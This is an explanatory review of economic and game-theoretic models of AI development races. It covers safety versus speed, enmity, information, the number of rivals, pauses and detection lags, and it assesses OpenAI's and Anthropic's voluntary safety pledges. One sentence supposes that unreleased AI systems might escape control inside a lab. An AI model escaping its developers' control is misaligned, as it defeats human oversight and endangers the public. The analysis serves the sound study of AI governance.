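Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount no matter how many rivals it has. But a team with four rivals would have won only one time in five, so it has less to lose by being careless. Adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

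Less enmity and a higher µ both make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology. The exception was to favor lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They saw more hope in reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The effect of information surprised them. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or spoil a race it was going to win, so it is cautious. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, even between two strong teams. When µ is large, close races are more common than races in which every team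 is weak, so the risk in the last row of the table doubles from 15 to 30 percent. At lower enmity and low µ the order reverses, as the third row shows, because a team that sees it is behind has less reason to fight for first place.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams might keep their knowledge to themselves where enmity or µ is high, but noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. They also defended the assumption that teams might not know their own capability, pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

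### The positional part and the hazard

The scoring rule makes the race positional. If every team cuts its safety by the same amount, all the scores rise equally and the same team wins. Teams sacrifice safety for rank, as in Frank's theory. Enmity measures how much rank matters to them. At zero enmity, no team cares about rank, and all choose total safety.

Teams share the risk of a disaster because it leaves them all with nothing, whoever caused it. But at full enmity the losers get nothing even without a disaster, so a team is deterred only by the risk to its own prize. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race, which means an agreement that suited the teams could still expose the public to more risk than it would accept.

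*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies, whose enmity can depend on money. It suggests that they may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, either because coming first brings only a modest advantage or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. In the model, a promise to share with rivals would lower enmity if the rivals believed it.

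### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argued that research depends partly on luck, and a journal version by Emery-Xu and colleagues followed in 2024. They kept the rest of the setup for two states building a dangerous military technology, but gave state *i* a chance of winning equal to

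e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*)),

where *k* is a state's score, e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 86 percent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state is then more likely to gain from cutting safety. It also determines whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety when they discover that they are close. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making capabilities public adds to the risk when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 and reduces it below that.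 States that know no one's capability, including their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

Luck makes the most difference to close rivals. In an even race, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points if *m* is 6, but by 0.25 if *m* is 1. Rivals who know they are level therefore become much more careful as luck grows more important. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to allow for the possibility of a wide gap, where a small cut in safety matters less to begin with, so its behavior changes more slowly.

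The paper's historical examples give its model uneven support. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that the two countries were closer than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite project a higher priority. A launch attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. This response fits the model's prediction for close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues also attribute the American missile build-up to a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by their own figures, most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles. The United States had 40 that year and more than 1,000 by 1965.

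The risk from a race between AI companies depends heavily on how decisive a small lead is. Public tests show the companies that they are nearly level, and in the original model, rivals who know this would take almost no precautions. But the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands so often that a slight lead today is probably a poor guide to who will reach a distant milestone first. If so, a small lead is not very decisive, and openness may be safer than secrecy. Companies might still treat a particular breakthrough as decisive, and their beliefs about that matter more than the index.

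Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each rival tests its technology during the race, the loser's carelessness endangers everyone too. In the example of two teams who know nothing, giving both teams' precautions equal weight lowers the safety level each chooses from 0.5 to 0.25, because caution still slows a team as much as before but brings it only half the benefit.

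### Whether more rivals mean more danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of adding competitors. Each player in his model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer is fairly careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and further rivals make everyone more careful, as long as the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

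The difference comes from who bears the risk and when. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins. Adding rivals hardly changes that danger, but it reduces what the player gains from a little more strength. For small prizes, this gain is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. The fraction is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. In the earlier model, where teams know nothing, adding rivals doesn't change what a team gains by being careless, but it reduces the added risk to that team, because its carelessness matters only if it wins.

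Even so, restraint is fragile in Polborn's model. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, so players who keep stricter ones fall behind without becoming any safer. The player who most wants to win therefore sets the limit for everyone. For the same reason, total recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium if a small advantage is decisive enough, however little the players value the prize.

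His result also depends on extra players adding no danger of their own. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examined the case where each new AI lab brings a separate hazard. As the number of labs grows, each may become more careful and put a smaller share of its compute into research, but in the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rises.

### Splitting the industry

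A year later, Polborn and two political economists at the University of Chicago found that more competitors do increase the danger when firms have limited resources. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the AI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

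A much cruder contest than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources, divided equally among its firms. A firm's chance of coming first equals its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the share of its own resources that it spends on safety. A firm that loses or causes a catastrophe gets nothing. Two firms would each put a third of their resources into speed, and five firms would each put in four ninths. The industry's spending on speed rises from 33 units to 44, and the chance of catastrophe from 33 to 44 percent. Spending 10 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 5 percent in relative terms when there are two firms and about 8 percent when there are five, so a firm has more reason to give up safety when there are five.

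Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose by building AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 300 if there is one, and the chance of one is 30 percent. The winner can expect to lose 20, but a firm that lets another win can expect to lose 90. Each firm would therefore rather be the winner, though all would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

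This could explain why some heads of AI companies invest billions in the technology while warning about it and asking for regulation. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to keep up, so a firm can want one for selfish reasons. But the model shows only that such behavior can be rational. A company might also support regulation because it would burden smaller rivals more.

The number of firms also affects whether limiting their resources would help. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because the firms can devote more to safety, but above that number it makes catastrophe more likely. A limit on compute could therefore backfire if there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety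 before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Mergers also have a drawback, since competition has brought customers better and cheaper models.

### One decision each

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan found a weaker effect. If one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all the labs together, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. How they respond depends on the prize, and they may not slow down at all.

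In both accounts, rivals respond to commitments that cannot change later. Gan's labs each choose a share of compute for research and keep it throughout, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. The ratchet described in that paper explains how teams might reach the equilibrium, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that a dynamic process would refine their model. No team in the model can observe a rival's restraint and then reciprocate, or punish a broken promise.

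This leaves out the clearest pattern in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where participants tended to copy what their opponent had done in the previous round. It also leaves out an option that real companies have. Because they release new models every few months, a company can slow down, see whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. Studying whether the threat of speeding up again is enough to keep everyone slow requires models in which rivals respond to each other over time.

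## Models in which all racers share the risk of catastrophe

Rivals who can watch each other and change speed at any time may behave very differently from rivals who choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied the first kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down together. They found that two firms that care only about profit can hold their research to a safe pace without government intervention if a disaster would end both firms' profits, the danger is high enough, and each firm can see what the other is doing.

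### Profits, safety and danger

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it whenever they like. If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm earns profits at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. The firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, so β measures the positional externality. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 while its rival stands still earns 22 percent more. If the rival advances by the same amount, the gain is only about 11 percent. Some of the progress cancels out, but two firms that advance together still both end up richer.

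A safety threshold is the highest capability an AI system can have at a given time without endangering anyone. It rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, as fast as the threshold rises.

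### Three levels of risk

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the real race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it. Fudenberg and Koh compared the effective hazard with two cutoffs, which come from weighing danger against growth. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both firms race instead of pacing, and by (1 − *g*)α for a firm that speeds up alone, because no extra progress by its rival reduces the gain.

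If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing together leaves the firms better off than pacing together, even after allowing for the danger. Racing is then an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between that cutoff and a higher one, (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

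With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so at an effective hazard of 0.9 the firms could either race or pace. The next table shows why the choice is close. It gives each firm's expected earnings, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit, if both start level at the threshold, the hazard above it is always 0.9, and neither firm ever changes speed. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time, as in the paper's example.

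| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

If the firms had to stick to one speed, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. But in the model, B sees A speed up and can immediately do the same. A firm that speeds up first then gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, which is less than it had before. B's threat to match A is credible because racing is B's best reply to a rival that races.

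The threat of a race deters the firms because they share the danger. Without any hazard, racing together would be worth 0.5 to each firm, and neither would mind starting a race. With a hazard of 0.9, both want to avoid a race, so each has a selfish reason to hold back as long as the other does.

Stronger rivalry makes this kind of restraint easier to sustain if the hazard is constant. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 and everything else stays the same, the first cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the second stays at 1.0. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms can therefore sustain pacing when β is 1.5 but not when it is 1. At the higher β, more of each firm's progress cancels out the other's, so they give up less by slowing down together, as in Frank's positional arms races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, greater enmity made the race more dangerous, because the teams choose only once and cannot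 respond to each other's moves.

Rivalry has a second effect if the hazard grows as capability rises further above the threshold. With a larger β, firms then give less weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race, which lowers the effective hazard and weakens their incentive for restraint.

Faster progress in safety also helps. If *g* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a constant hazard of 0.9 racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms gain less from outpacing safety when safety advances quickly. But Fudenberg and Koh also considered a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily above the threshold. If it rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

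### When one firm slows down first

Real firms are seldom exactly level. In the paper's example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader starts to pace while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader has then gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. If the rival keeps racing and the former leader has to race too, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

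If the rival also starts pacing once it has caught up, the paper's formula gives the leader about 0.370. Whether the leader should start pacing therefore depends on what the rival will do later, and a leader will race if it doubts that its rival will pace. Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, so the leader always has to give up its lead.

Two equally advanced firms also prefer to race if they have already gone too far beyond the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger without growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, during which a racing firm would advance by about 0.12.

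Self-interested firms may also show less restraint than the public wants. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the losses to society would find it easier to hold back. They also show that sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing, an arrangement they would willingly keep even though it exposes everyone to the hazard.

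### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies train systems and use them internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added this delay to the model by assuming that a new system becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival believes that both are pacing. Once the rival notices, it races too, but it can never catch up because the cheater is already going at full speed.

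The longest lag at which pacing can still work depends on the danger. The figures below come from the paper's formula with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a constant hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The units of time are abstract, so a lag of 0.61 can't be converted into months. But a firm that raced unseen for that long would have a lead of about 0.3, and its profits would be about 36 percent higher than if the two firms were level. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, secrecy no longer matters, because breaking away is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never responds. But racing together is still an equilibrium at every lag.

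Firms could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress, as long as their rivals do too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the testing organization METR, could shorten or remove the lag. The calculation assumes that unreleased systems are harmless. If these systems can escape control inside a lab, outsiders have reason to want early information even when the firms would keep pacing without it.

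Better information is less clearly helpful when firms cannot restart after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied that case two months earlier. It quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

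In this earlier model, danger comes from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop. Suppose profits follow the same formula as before, with α = 2 and β = 1, and the hazard rises with capability. Both firms would be best off if they stopped together when the hazard reached 1. Instead, they go on until it reaches 2, when a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. If one firm stopped earlier, its rival would carry on to that point, and the first firm could not punish it by starting again. This suggests that companies may agree more easily to a reversible pause than to a permanent stop.

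If firms take long enough to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is eventually certain. With faster detection, the firms always stop in the end, but each prefers to stop second. In a later version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a war of attrition and find that the firms overshoot the earlier stopping point by an amount comparable to the average delay in detection.

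A firm may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's simplest case leads to disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, the firms can again stop at once.

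### Separating the contest from the hazard

None of these models shows how much of a race's speed comes from rivalry over rank and how much from others bearing part of the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to separate the two. His model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its systems more capable, and keeps that share fixed. Five percent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

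A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main example, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, instead of one time in three. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. Delay can reduce this danger because safety knowledge builds up, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research produced no knowledge, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because a slower takeoff would only leave everyone exposed for longer.

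Each lab goes too fast for two reasons. The first is that the contest is positional in Frank's sense, since a lab can improve its chance of the prize only by reducing the others' chances. The second is the "hazard externality", which arises because the labs share the hazard. In a race of three labs, each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the other two stand to lose as much as it does.

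Gan asked how much a month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint value, the answer is *r*, the monthly discount rate, because delay costs the labs only time. For a racing lab it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that would make all three labs better off.

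The next table shows what happens when one or both reasons disappear. The 37 months in the second row come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

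A common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The share of that reduction attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 percent and accounts for 91 percent of the reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

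The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. So the share of the danger due to the contest has no single correct value. With either reason alone, the labs would spend at most about 3 percent of their compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent when both are present.

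### What would slow the labs down

If one of the three labs alone adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. If one lab makes a milder promise, to spend 10 percent on research, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if every lab did the same. In this example, very small cuts by one lab don't change its rivals' choices. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond by speeding up.

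Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a pledge can hold if the danger is high enough. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what labs can do after someone cheats. Gan's labs cannot retaliate, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can match a rival's speed as soon as they see it. A pledge among real companies would fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how quickly each company could detect a breach and respond.

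If every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would end. Each lab's research would also advance all of them equally, so each would weigh the full danger against the full benefit. That would remove the hazard externality, and the labs would choose the same average pace as under a common rule without anyone imposing it. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Any of these would give the labs a reason to speed up again.

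In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so each lab has as much to gain from going faster as before. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If all the labs put 25 percent of their compute into safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves less for customers. With 25 percent of compute going to safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

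The same thing happens when Gan makes safety research more productive than in the main example. The labs race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The model does not assess how well the accord's auditors would work, so these figures indicate only what better safety work could achieve while labs remain free to choose their speed.

A common rule with a time limit would also achieve much less than an open-ended one. If it could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, it could at best reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. The open-ended rule amounts to an almost complete halt in capability research for years. It looks so attractive partly because the model ignores what customers would lose by waiting for better AI and any money the labs earn from them in the meantime.

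### A scenario, not a measurement

Gan's inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. He took the three companies, the 18 months at full speed and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The example also assumes that government caps on risk would reduce the chance to 40 percent, and he used that figure to set how quickly safety research lowers the risk. He then chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The model calculates the 69 months from these inputs.

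This choice also partly determines the conclusion about the contest. At the assumed racing speed, another month of delay would remove 8.3 percent of the hazard. Discounting and the hazard externality explain why labs would refuse a delay that removed up to 0.75 percent, and the contest has to explain the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is counted first and 20 percent when it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality then explains the larger part.

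The method fails if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because the hazard externality and discounting alone would then push the labs beyond the assumed speed, leaving no effect to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, which is below that limit. He argues that the figure in his model should be higher because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed and the surveys do not. Anyone who thinks the danger is small even in such a takeoff has little reason to accept his estimate of how much the contest matters.

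The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within less time, so a lab has more reason to get through it quickly. No strength of contest makes 50 percent the best choice, because the lab would do better by almost stopping or by racing as hard as it could. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs in a takeoff of 12 months or less put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most they can. The method also fails when a pause reduces the danger too little, or when the danger comes mostly from having powerful systems in use rather than from building new ones.

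### A pause that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to two countries that agree to pause. One is six months ahead, and each may be tempted to advance in secret. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. If the other country detects a secret project early enough, it can restart its own research before it loses its position.

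The time for such a response shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement. Their stocks of compute keep growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. After two years, the country behind could catch up in less than six months. Deterring a secret project would then take more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the two can sustain the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause at all.

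The agreement lasts longer, about 25 months, if both sides also commit to safety research that the other can check, because this makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar resources. If the country behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These results depend on the benefits and costs assumed for each country, and it remains an equilibrium throughout for both countries to race. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified five-year pause between the United States and China, almost twice as long as the longest of these examples.

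## Voluntary safety promises by AI companies

Since 2018, AI companies have promised to help a rival that is close to success, to pause on their own, to match their rivals' precautions, and to adopt safety controls together. Each promise depends on a guess about how competitors will behave. In most formal models of the race, a company that slows down alone falls behind and makes everyone only a little safer. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise in February 2026 for roughly that reason. Yet in the following months OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training while its rivals were still close.

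### Helping a rival that is ahead

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

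The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows why it could be sensible for a trailing team to drop out of a race. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5, so a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own. If they race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its AI then has a 60 percent chance of success, which is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If the follower, which would have lost anyway, drops out, the leader no longer has to compete and can choose total safety. That is worth 1 to the leader and raises the follower's payoff from 0.3 to 0.5.

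But the leader has to be sure that the follower won't rejoin the race. Once the leader takes every precaution, the follower could return, win with a safety level just below 0.7, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. At full enmity, the follower gets nothing whether it races or drops out, so it has no reason to help. This may be why OpenAI limited its promise to projects whose values it shared.

OpenAI also kept the decision to itself, since the Charter names nobody outside the company who could declare that a rival was close enough or careful enough. The Charter says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and a company that believes this will find it hard to conclude that a competitor deserves to win. The trigger would also be difficult to apply when the leading lab changes every few weeks. If two nearly equal labs had both made the promise, each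 might think that the other should stop.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. A cap of this kind makes the prize smaller without requiring anyone to judge a rival. In the simple contest between two rivals, halving the prize halves what each spends.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise to stop and assist. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply to labs that are level with each other, which the Charter's older clause does not cover. But there is no set trigger for this cooperation, and OpenAI would not have to give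 up its own project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers the old promise to be in force.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

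However, Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. It also hoped that when a model reached one of the danger levels, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. One company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and Anthropic counted on having help by the time it needed them.

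Anthropic says its safety policy partly worked. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own success here, and the timing alone doesn't prove that its competitors were following its example. Still, they probably wouldn't have adopted public safety frameworks so soon if they had expected to lose by it.

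The danger levels were much harder to use than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. It took the precautions anyway, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade others.

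Anthropic did not get the help it had counted on. It wrote that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. The policy's higher levels might also require protection that no company could provide alone. The research organization RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable intelligence services from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat their purpose.

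Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the decision to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

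The strength of this argument depends on how the risks from several labs combine. It fits Polborn's model, where only the loosest restrictions count, but not Gan's, where one lab slowing down alone still removes about a quarter as much risk as a common rule would. A company that accepted Gan's model could keep its pledge for the public's benefit, though at a disadvantage to itself. Anthropic also argues that a lab far from the frontier can't do useful safety research, which is plausible but convenient, since any company can use it to justify keeping up.

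The new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for AI that could speed up research, which Anthropic defines as a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, complete records of its important development work, and tests of its safeguards. For the industry, it recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also promises a report on its risks every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some cases.

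*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It gave up a promise about the future, which many of its critics think was the part that mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

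The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document. But in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A pledge to pause works in the same way only if the company can't abandon it when competition gets stronger. Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

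### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the unconditional pledge with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The commitments cover "highly capable" models, such as those that could greatly accelerate research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
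| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when keeping its old pledge would have hurt the company most. The first commitment will also rarely apply if the competition stays as close as it has been on Epoch's index. A company that keeps a much better model private might have a significant lead, but to be sure, it would need to know what its rivals were keeping private.

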